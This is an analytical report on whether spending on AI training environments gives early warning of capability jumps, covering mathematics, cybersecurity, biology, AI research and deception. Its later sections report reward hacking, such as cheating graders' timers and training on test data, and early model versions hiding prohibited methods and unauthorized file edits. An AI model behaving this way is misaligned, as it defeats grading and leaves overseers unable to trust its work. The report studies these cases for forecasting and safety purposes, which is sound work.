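That trend describes mathematics as a whole, though, and AI's own ability may have risen more smoothly. A small gain in ability may take a model from solving no open problems to solving many. Progress has been steadier on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. The score on its hardest tier rose from 27.1% with GPT-5.4 to 35.4% with GPT-5.5.

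The number of solved problems also depends on how many a company tries. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received, so at the same rate a list of 400 would have produced about 37 results. Even human records of open problems depend partly on how hard people look for existing solutions. A website that tracks the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems changed 111 of them to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

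### Did the indicator fail, or was the investment hidden?

Someone tracking purchases would have missed several kinds of investment in mathematics. Barber and Denain note that most mathematics problems need no environment, because the model only has to give an answer. Such tasks are also relatively easy to produce, and developers were moving more task creation in-house.

Training on formal proofs requires even fewer purchases. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so it can grade attempts without a solution from an expert. A developer could turn any precisely stated conjecture into a task and pay only for computing. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of OpenAI's October results. According to the company's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model had also formalised its August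 results. This shows that the model could write formal proofs, but not that OpenAI had used them to train it.

Investment in other domains may also have helped. OpenAI's Olympiad model came from a family of coding models, and most of the transfer experiments found that training in other subjects improves mathematics.

Some of the relevant spending took place after training. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is too little to notice in the budget of a company that spends billions on computing.

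Developers may have kept using old tasks even as demand for new ones fell. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees called mathematics and code the most plentiful kinds of training material. Patel and Kourabi reported in June 2025 that laboratories were hiring people with doctorates in science and mathematics to write difficult questions. A forecaster who tracked the total number of tasks, rather than new orders, might have rated mathematics much higher.

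These explanations are plausible, but an outsider who ranked domains by reported demand in January 2026 would still have placed mathematics near the bottom. And if every unexpected jump counts as evidence of hidden investment, no jump could count against the hypothesis. However, the report of demand was a hedged remark from one person, and actual spending records might have given a different result.

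Extrapolating from test scores would have worked better. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI still struggled with high school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems meant only for top experts. Before the results of mid-2026, Epoch AI thought this progress meant that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, but it didn't predict the scale. In August, AI had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's own collection, according to a comment on Understanding AI.

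### The record by domain

| Domain | First public sign of investment | Improvement | Lead time | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Release of o1, September 2024 | Olympiad gold, July 2025; size against trend unknown | 10 months | Investment came first | Medium |
| Software engineering | Release of o1, September 2024 | Fast rise across successive benchmarks | No distinct jump to date | Supports steady improvement, not a jump | Medium |
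| Computer use | Specialised models, by July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025; 0 to 6 months ahead of trend | 2 months | Possible jump with little warning | Low |
| Documents and spreadsheets | Interviews, January 2026 | 12 points on GDPval by March 2026; no earlier trend | 2 months | Improvement came after the signal, but may not be a jump | Low |
| Research mathematics | None; interviews in January 2026 suggested falling demand | 32 of 100 prominent problems in six months of 2026 | None | Missed | High for reported purchases, low for all investment |

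Only competition mathematics had a lead time long enough to build a new test, which took six months in the case of Terminal-Bench.

### Funded domains that did not jump

Finance and law may be examples of investment without a jump. Halluminate sells finance environments to most of the leading American laboratories, and Mercor recruits bankers and lawyers to write tasks. But nearly every model scored zero in both fields when SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks, in November 2026. The best model at launch scored 12% across all 11 domains, and by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3%.

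The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. GDPx's makers wanted tasks that the best models could rarely solve, and in these two fields an attempt earns credit only if it meets the full standard. A model that is close to learning the work therefore scores the same as one that is nowhere near it, so Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that gives partial credit. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* page lists the specialist companies that supplied the tasks. If these companies also sell training tasks, they benefit when the models do badly.

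GPT-5.5 provides another comparison, because OpenAI reported its results in several domains beside those of GPT-5.4, which had come out seven weeks earlier.

| Test | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.6 | 31% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 3.7 | 15% |
| GDPval (office work) | 1.9 | 11% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 8.3 | 11% |
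| Toolathlon (long tasks across applications) | 1.0 | 2% |

Mathematics gained the most points, and the two tests closest to office workflows gained the fewest. This is roughly the reverse of what Barber and Denain's interviews would have suggested. But a model that already scores 83% has less room to gain, and measuring the share of failures removed partly corrects for this. Command-line work improved most on that measure, as expected for the domain with the highest demand, and mathematics was level with GDPval. The results fit the investment record for coding but not for office work, though they come from a single pair of models.

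### Jumps without visible funding

Patel and Kourabi describe one ability that seems to have appeared without dedicated investment. OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about the details. A program can check such answers, but Patel and Kourabi say nobody had explicitly trained the model for this task. They attribute the ability to the model's general skill with images and tools. They give no earlier trend for comparison, so this is only a possible jump.

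New software around an existing model can also raise scores sharply. On its own, o3 scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. That same week, it scored 56.0% using an agent framework, software that organises the model's work, from the company Simular. The work of building that framework would not appear in any record of spending on training environments. A forecaster could easily mistake such a gain for the result of training, because many benchmark tables list models and frameworks side by side.

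### The problem with starting from successes

Mathematics, coding, computer use and office work are well-known examples partly because AI has improved at them so much, so choosing them introduces selection bias. Suppose developers invest heavily in ten domains and capabilities jump in three. Someone who starts with those three will find heavy investment before every jump, and may never look at the other seven domains. Developers also spend something on almost every valuable kind of work, so a search for earlier investment will nearly always find some.

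The available tests add to the bias because evaluators tend to measure work that developers and customers care about. At the start of 2026, Artificial Analysis removed competition mathematics and coding from its main index and added office work, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. A jump in a domain that gets little attention might not show up on any benchmark.

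Someone who already knows the outcome can also choose whichever first sign of investment fits the hypothesis. For the mathematics results of July 2026, counting from the release of o1 gives a lead time of 22 months, while counting from the report on hiring people with doctorates gives 13. The interviews of January 2026 give a false signal.

The accounts from January 2026 are more useful because they were written before anyone knew how the year would turn out. Between them, the two accounts, one by Barber and Denain and the other by Kourabi and Patel, described rising or very high demand in coding, computer use, office workflows and biology, and growing spending on photography, music and design. Mathematics was the only domain in which either account suggested a decline. Models did improve at coding, computer use and office workflows during 2026, although no clear jump stands out. Biology,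 photography, music and design seem to lack a widely used test with a long enough trend to judge.

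## Would investment give warning of dangerous capabilities?

Early warning matters most for abilities that can cause harm, because defenders need time to prepare before a capable model spreads. The clearest test so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release, so it gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Cybersecurity, unlike office work, has an earlier trend to compare with, and Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of that trend.

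### Measuring the jump

Epoch AI's measure, the Cyber-ECI, combines about fifteen security benchmarks in much the same way as the general Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests of many subjects. The method gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability on the same scale, and looks for the values that best fit the published scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

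A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model's ability can be estimated from results on only some of the benchmarks, which helps because developers and institutes rarely run the same set.

Epoch AI adjusts scores on benchmarks that contain impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, for example, a model reads descriptions of 898 real software flaws and tries to turn each one into a working attack. The benchmark's makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI sets the ceiling for full marks at 65%, or 584 flaws. A model that succeeds on 292 then scores 50% instead of 33%. The results hold for any ceiling of at least 50%.

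On this index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. It scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some people concluded from early comparisons that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, but they were often looking at the early version.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6,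 the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems.

Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. The evidence for a jump in finding them is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand searches of one operating system cost less than $20,000. At that price, $100 million would pay for about five million searches, which could find many flaws even with an older model.

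Older models were already good at finding security flaws. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code without special instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this work is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

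### General gains or security training?

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, attribute the jump to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities."

The alternative explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks, perhaps for the first time on a large scale. This explanation comes from outside the company and relies on no inside information. The main evidence is that the model's scores rose enormously in security, substantially in coding and less in most other subjects. A larger base model usually brings moderate gains across many subjects, while a spike in one subject more often comes from training on tasks in that subject.

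Security also suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Models can practise on a vast amount of public software, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had isolated computing set-ups for coding tasks and had been building security tests for its safety checks. Turning those tests into training environments would have been fairly easy.

But uneven scores can arise without dedicated training. An attack may need dozens of steps, and in long tasks like this, a moderate gain in reliability at each step can look like a new skill. This may partly explain the most striking comparison that Carlini and colleagues report. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

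Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives more detail on a formal version of the Firefox test. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, so many successes do not mean many different attacks. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

The system card also gives evidence of general progress. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, ability rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on when the later period begins. The estimate is imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to its staff's research advances, which it keeps secret.

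Anthropic's statement may also be consistent with some security training. Anthropic disclosed in *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) that a small team had worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided skills that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If this work continued, Mythos Preview could have practised defensive tasks extensively and become skilled at exploitation without being explicitly trained for it. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

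*Is Mythos good at cyber*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a third possibility, that the model learned to hack by cheating in its training environments. Anthropic did see some of this cheating, known as reward hacking, during training. In later tests of AI research skills, the model also found two tricks that Anthropic had not seen in those tests. In one, it moved a calculation outside the part of the program that the grader was timing. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Both tricks required finding a weakness in a computer system, but they don't show that cheating in training produced the model's security skills.

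Whether investment in environments could have predicted the jump depends largely on which explanation is right. If Anthropic trained the model on security tasks, it invested in the domain before the jump, and a complete record of spending could have revealed that. If the skills came from coding and other agent work, as the transfer experiments suggest is possible, a forecaster tracking only security would have missed the jump and should have tracked coding. If the cause was reward hacking, the number of poorly protected environments would matter more than their subject. If the main cause was a secret research advance, no record of spending on environments would have helped.

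### What evidence could settle it?

About half of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend appeared between its early and final versions. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead of trend when it came out later in April, and the final version was seven months ahead. Developers normally finish the base model before they begin reinforcement learning, so the gain between versions probably came from later training and not from the model's size. But that training would have included coding and other agent work as well as any security tasks.

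OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison because the company disclosed when it began training models directly on security. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes this coding model as the first that OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles | 67.4% | 77.6% | 31% |
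| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% | 37% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 38.2% | 64.7% | 43% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repository problems) | 56.4% | 56.8% | 1% |

The security score rose by ten points, but command-line work and computer use improved more. The security gain could have come from the direct training, whatever improved the other two skills, or both.

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is slightly better evidence for dedicated training. OpenAI had optimised it for coding and advertised much stronger cybersecurity skills (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). But it scored 67.4% on the security puzzles, about the same as the ordinary GPT-5.2's 67.7%. In this one case, extra training in coding brought no measurable gain in security.

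Anthropic also seems to think security skills are at least partly separable from general ability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, released about a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the company experimented with reducing these skills during training. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview in security but also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show how well the experiment worked.

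Later documents from Anthropic don't settle the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, describes the training data as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but does not break it down by domain. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at security than Mythos Preview, so whatever caused the jump did not produce a second one two months later.

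Anthropic's later statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that the company moved its high-risk security tests to better-isolated systems and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. This shows that Anthropic considers some of its training environments hazardous, but not which ones it used to train Mythos Preview.

Anthropic could provide much more informative evidence by publishing the number of security tasks in each training run, with dates. Better still, it could train two copies of the same base model, one with security tasks and one without, and test how well each exploits vulnerabilities. If the copy without security tasks did nearly as well, the exploitation skills would have come mostly from general training.

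### Signals before April 2026

The earliest clear signal was Anthropic's October 2025 announcement about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to rely on general progress alone to help defenders. With ten attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the security puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, about twice as many as a model from February 2025. It also matched or beat the larger Opus 4.1 in many security skills.

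A job advertisement gave a more specific signal. Anthropic's *Research Engineer Cybersecurity RL*, which a job site dates to 11 February 2026, sought someone for the company's "Cybersecurity RL team". The duties included building reinforcement learning environments and putting the results into "production training runs", although the advertisement described the purpose as defensive. The version on Anthropic's own site, *Research Engineer*, offers a salary of $300,000 to $405,000. Ten such salaries would total $3 million to $4 million a year, far too little to notice in the company's accounts.

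The job was advertised only 13 days before Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff, so whoever filled it could hardly have influenced that version, though the team already existed.

The vendor market gave much less warning. Bugcrowd, which organises outside researchers to look for flaws in customers' software, bought Mayhem Security in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026). Two Carnegie Mellon University researchers had founded Mayhem in 2012 to automate security testing. An observer could easily have taken the purchase for an ordinary expansion of Bugcrowd's testing business.

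Its importance for AI training became clear on 21 May 2026, when Bugcrowd launched hundreds of thousands of security environments based on real flaws in open-source software. A model can practise finding, exploiting and fixing these flaws, with a score at every step. In its press release, Bugcrowd (2026) said leading developers of language models were already using the product. Some must have begun before the launch, but it isn't known whether any began before April.

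| Date | Public event | Distance from the Mythos Preview announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Anthropic discloses a team working on defensive security skills | 6 months before |
| November 2025 | Bugcrowd buys Mayhem Security | About 5 months before |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI advertises stronger security skills in GPT-5.2-Codex | Almost 4 months before |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI discloses direct training of GPT-5.3-Codex to find flaws | 2 months before |
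| 11 February 2026 | A job site lists a vacancy on Anthropic's Cybersecurity RL team | 8 weeks before |
| 21 May 2026 | Bugcrowd launches its security environments | 6 weeks after |
| 7 September 2026 | Anthropic advertises another cybersecurity RL post, in Zürich | 5 months after |

The September vacancy, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), suggests that the company was still investing in the field well after the jump.

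The earliest signal came about six months ahead, which is how long it took to build a new version of Terminal-Bench, but the signals would have been of limited use to a forecaster. Anthropic's October announcement gave no budget or number of tasks, and it concerned a model whose scores are already part of the trend that Mythos Preview exceeded. It also pointed to finding and patching flaws, while the clearest jump was in exploiting them, so a forecaster who trusted it would have expected progress in the wrong area.

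OpenAI's disclosure fits the hypothesis better. Less than three months after the company disclosed that it trained models directly in security, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of trend. But the larger jump came from the company that denied training explicitly for security, so disclosed training was a poor predictor of the size of the jump.

When Kourabi and Patel described the market in January 2026, their examples of the many domains for which companies were creating environments included chip design, accounting and medical records, but not security. Hindsight also probably makes the warning look clearer than it was. A fair test would count similar job advertisements and product announcements in fields where no capability jump followed.

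Bugcrowd's launch also complicates measuring future jumps. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was also releasing ExploitBench, a benchmark of how well models exploit flaws. ExploitBench is one of four tests that account for much of Mythos Preview's rise on the Cyber-ECI. If developers train on Bugcrowd's environments and evaluators then use its benchmark, scores may rise more than general security ability does.

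### Biology

Investment in laboratory biology should be easier to see, because training on laboratory experiments is slow and expensive. Kourabi and Patel report that an experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and that many take days. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, and a round of 1,000 tasks would cost $32 million. If each experiment took three days and a laboratory could run 100 at a time, the round would take more than five years. A software developer could run the same number of coding attempts in days or hours.

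Developers therefore look for cheaper ways to give feedback. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to train an AI scientist, plans to test ideas in increasingly realistic simulations before trying them in a physical laboratory. One of OpenAI's benchmarks uses rubrics to grade scientific work step by step. Developers can also train on existing results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 samples in a public database.

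None of these methods removes the need for real experiments, and the facilities that run them are hard to hide. Medra plans a laboratory with hundreds of robots to supply biological data to AI developers. OpenAI set up basic robotic systems so that GPT-5 could propose changes to an experimental procedure, receive the results and try again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships with drug companies, though Anthropic's work concentrates on speeding up drug development and approval. A laboratory takes time to build and usually involves premises, equipment and outside partners. Outsiders might therefore have a year or more of warning that a developer was training models on new experiments, whereas a batch of security tasks could be ready within weeks.

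However, the warning would not be specific. Observers couldn't tell from a laboratory built to find medicines whether the resulting models could also help someone cause harm. Dangerous help may not even require new experiments. A model can learn a lot about biology from published papers, and it can practise analysing biological data on an ordinary computer, where a program can often check the answer. Training of this kind costs little and is no easier to detect than training in coding.

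The two system cards show a different pattern in biology than in security. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was more capable in biology than earlier models but that its risk profile was effectively similar, even though its security skills had improved sharply. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

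Five months before the June assessment, Kourabi and Patel reported that Anthropic's interest in biology was growing. This is the order the indicator would predict. But the assessments are threshold judgements with no trend line, so they can't show whether biology capabilities advanced sooner than expected. General progress alone may also have been enough to produce the change.

### AI research

Skill at AI research could be dangerous less directly, since a model that speeds up the development of its successors would leave less time to prepare for them. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

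The laboratories seem to build most of the relevant environments themselves. Their staff know which research problems matter, and their code and past experiments provide realistic tasks that no vendor could copy. An Anthropic job listing mentions one in-house team that teaches Claude to write fast code for AI chips and another that builds long, highly realistic training environments. Laboratories also buy some environments, as Google DeepMind has done for machine learning. But much of the investment goes to salaries and computing that the developer would be paying for anyway, which makes it even harder to detect than a secret purchase.

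The kind of research also matters, and making code faster is easy to grade with a test and a timer. On one such task in the April system card, Mythos Preview made a program for training language models about 52 times faster on average, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. A human expert would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Some attempts at this task cheated the timer, and Anthropic excluded them from the score.

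An external group gave the model a harder assignment, based on unpublished machine learning research. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the research's five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that this much progress would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. They noted that the assignment was easier to check than most AI research, with a clear goal and fairly quick feedback.

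Even so, Mythos Preview missed the last insight and did not complete the assignment. Anthropic reports that the model had limited time, but also that it misjudged the quality of its ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Practice that might correct these weaknesses is expensive. If testing one idea costs $1,000 in computing, 64 attempts at a single task cost $64,000, twice as much as in the biology example. Environments with quick checks are therefore likely to improve the engineering side of AI research first. A jump there would be important, but it would be weak evidence of whether models were close to inventing their own methods.

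AI models have shown no clear jump in their ability to do AI research so far. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be on its expected trend in this area and well below the level of the company's engineers. If a model did break from the trend, its developer would probably know long before anyone outside, because the developer's staff would be the first to use it.

### Persuasion and deception

Some dangerous abilities might improve without anyone buying or building an environment for them. To make assistants more helpful, developers train models on human judgements of which answer is better, and Anthropic finds people to make these comparisons through outside data companies. But people can't check every answer they judge, so they may rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a correct one. Training would then strengthen whatever makes answers convincing, while spending records would show only ordinary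 work on conversation.

Deception can arise in a similar way from tasks with automatic graders. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a coding task. Six follow the rules and succeed, six break a rule openly and fail the grader's check, and two break the same rule but hide it. Eight attempts pass, and each of the two that hid the violation receives as much credit as an honest one. The model therefore learns a little about concealment from training that the developer paid for as coding practice.

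Early versions of Mythos Preview showed behaviour of this kind. One version obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then worked out a separate answer and reasoned that its final figure should not be too accurate. Another used a flaw to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic found such episodes in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions and no clear case in the final version. It believes the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic does not trace the behaviour to particular training tasks, so the link to flawed graders is plausible but unproven.

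Mythos 5 provides more direct evidence of a side effect of training. Anthropic looked for signs, in the model's reasoning and internal activity, that it was taking into account that it was being graded. These signs became more common as training went on and were more frequent in some groups of coding environments than in others, though presumably nobody had commissioned a task to teach this behavior.

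Spending by domain is therefore the wrong indicator for persuasion and deception, and developers have to test models directly, though those tests can also fail. Anthropic regularly ran automated tests of Mythos Preview's behaviour during training, but they could not closely imitate long working sessions on networked computers, and the company did not know how serious the risk was when it first gave early versions to its own staff.

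## Does more investment speed progress or only sustain it?

Rising investment in training environments would not produce a capability jump if AI already needs that rise to keep improving at its usual pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this in September 2025 in response to a common prediction that performance would leap once good environments arrived. Those who predicted this reasoned that developers had greatly increased the computing they used for reinforcement learning but had wasted much of it on poor environments, because good ones were hard to get quickly.

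Greenblatt agreed that environments would improve and that this would matter. But in the Redwood Research article, he wrote that he expected better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included them. Suppose a general index rises 14 points a year, and 5 of those points come from better environments. The index will rise another 14 points next year if environments improve as much as they did this year, but only 9 if they stop improving. Environments would push the index above its trend only if they began to improve faster.

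Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to other advances. He sees a steady trend as the sum of many hard-won improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Promising ideas are therefore normal, and a lack of them would suggest a coming slowdown. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and, less certainly, large-scale training of models to predict text. At that rate, the chance of another in any year is about 10%.

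### Delays, self-built environments and failed runs

One objection is that spending takes time to have an effect. If developers only recently began to buy good environments, models released in 2025 could not have benefited much. Greenblatt replies that the money and staff would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful. The trend also already reflects the shifts in priorities that companies make all the time. He allows for an exception if good environments are a much better use of resources than the work they replace and developers have had little of the benefit so far, but he saw little public evidence for this.

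The exception looks more plausible for environments than for most inputs, because they are cheap compared with computing. A company that spends $20 billion a year could put $1 billion into environments by cutting its other spending by 5%. Purchases in 2025 also seem to have been small. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic was the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, spending tens of millions of dollars a year on them. If environments did drive much of the progress in 2025, developers probably made many of them themselves, and the trend may not yet include the effect of much larger purchases.

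Another objection is that AI systems will soon build good environments themselves, and that models trained in them will build even better ones. Greenblatt thinks this could eventually accelerate progress, but he expects the effect to be gradual because AI will help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones alone. He guesses that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments. If so, a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do this work, which he expected in about three years.

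Some people also expected a leap once developers stopped making mistakes in their largest training runs. Greenblatt agrees that these runs often go wrong, since a company gets only one or a few attempts at each new scale, frequently on new equipment. By the time its engineers have solved the problems, the company is moving to a larger scale and meeting new ones. But he argues that avoiding the mistakes is unlikely to be worth more than a fourfold increase in computing, which he equates with about half a year of progress, because a company whose largest runs kept failing could train at a quarter of the size until it had fixed the faults.

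Half a year is small compared with the long-run trend, but it is significant compared with the jumps that matter for early warning. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of trend in cybersecurity. A developer that corrected a serious training fault all at once could produce a similar jump with no preceding spending on environments.

Greenblatt also considered a rumoured advance in checking answers, which OpenAI reportedly used for its gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad. He guessed that it would matter little outside mathematics and add less than three months of progress in software engineering.

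### What happened by late 2026

The usual yardstick for this debate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A month before his article, Greenblatt summarised the trend in a LessWrong post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The horizon's doubling time had historically been about 210 days, but fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but it did not, and he saw no very large jump.

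The pace then quickened a little and stayed high. Greenblatt later put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the test that METR released in November 2026, which has much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the original version.

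Whether this supports Greenblatt depends on where the trend begins, because progress in 2026 looks like a continuation of the pace of 2024 and 2025 but is clearly faster than in the years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds an acceleration in three of four measures: its general index, the METR time horizon and a combined mathematics index. On these measures, models that reason at length before answering show a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The first wave of investment in reinforcement learning may therefore have sped up progress, and later investment may have sustained the new pace. Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes in the same few months, such as letting models use more computing per answer.

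The time horizon is also an imprecise measure. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called that forecast much too conservative, because the estimate for the best model had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 within 2.5 months. But the 95% interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

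Doublings of a model's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from two minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this effect can't explain their recent gains.

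Greenblatt's forecast was most clearly wrong for software tasks that are easy to check. In September 2025, he extrapolated that in about three years models would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. By March 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he tentatively believed that models had already reached a horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks if they needed no new ideas. That would put the milestone about two and a half years early for this narrower class of work. He had expected the horizon to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long.

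He had also expected progress in 2026 to be slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster. His main reasons were that new models had beaten his expectations, that computing power for training was about to grow, mostly for text prediction, and that better software around a model could get more work out of it. He did not list a sudden improvement in environments. He attributes the lead in easily checked work partly to a model's ability to write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes for as long as it runs. A task that a program can check is thus easier to train on and easier to complete after training, but only the training advantage depends on environments.

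Judgement improved more slowly. Greenblatt suspects that it comes mainly from initial training or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that it doesn't carry over well between fields. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate progress on real work. The internal tasks that models completed with 80% reliability were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the same models' benchmark scores implied. From June to October 2026, the length of these tasks at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated trend.

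### How much of the work can AI do?

By late 2026, AI could do much of the programming for environments but was worse at deciding what they should contain. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had coding agents rewrite slow environments as fast ones for less than $10 each. Simulation takes up 50–90% of reinforcement learning time in the kinds of environment they studied, so the time savings can be large. But the agents started with a working original and could check their copy against it, whereas a new kind of accounting task has no original to copy.

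In an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a builder of office environments called people "really central" to the process. The work includes filling a simulated company with messages and documents, copying its software, and writing tasks with graders.

In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. An evaluation can also serve as a training environment, so this is fairly direct evidence that models still lacked the judgement to design environments alone.

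The length of the work seems less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Greenblatt thought a new class of environments would take about that long to build. People at OpenAI still decided what to work on and which results to pursue.

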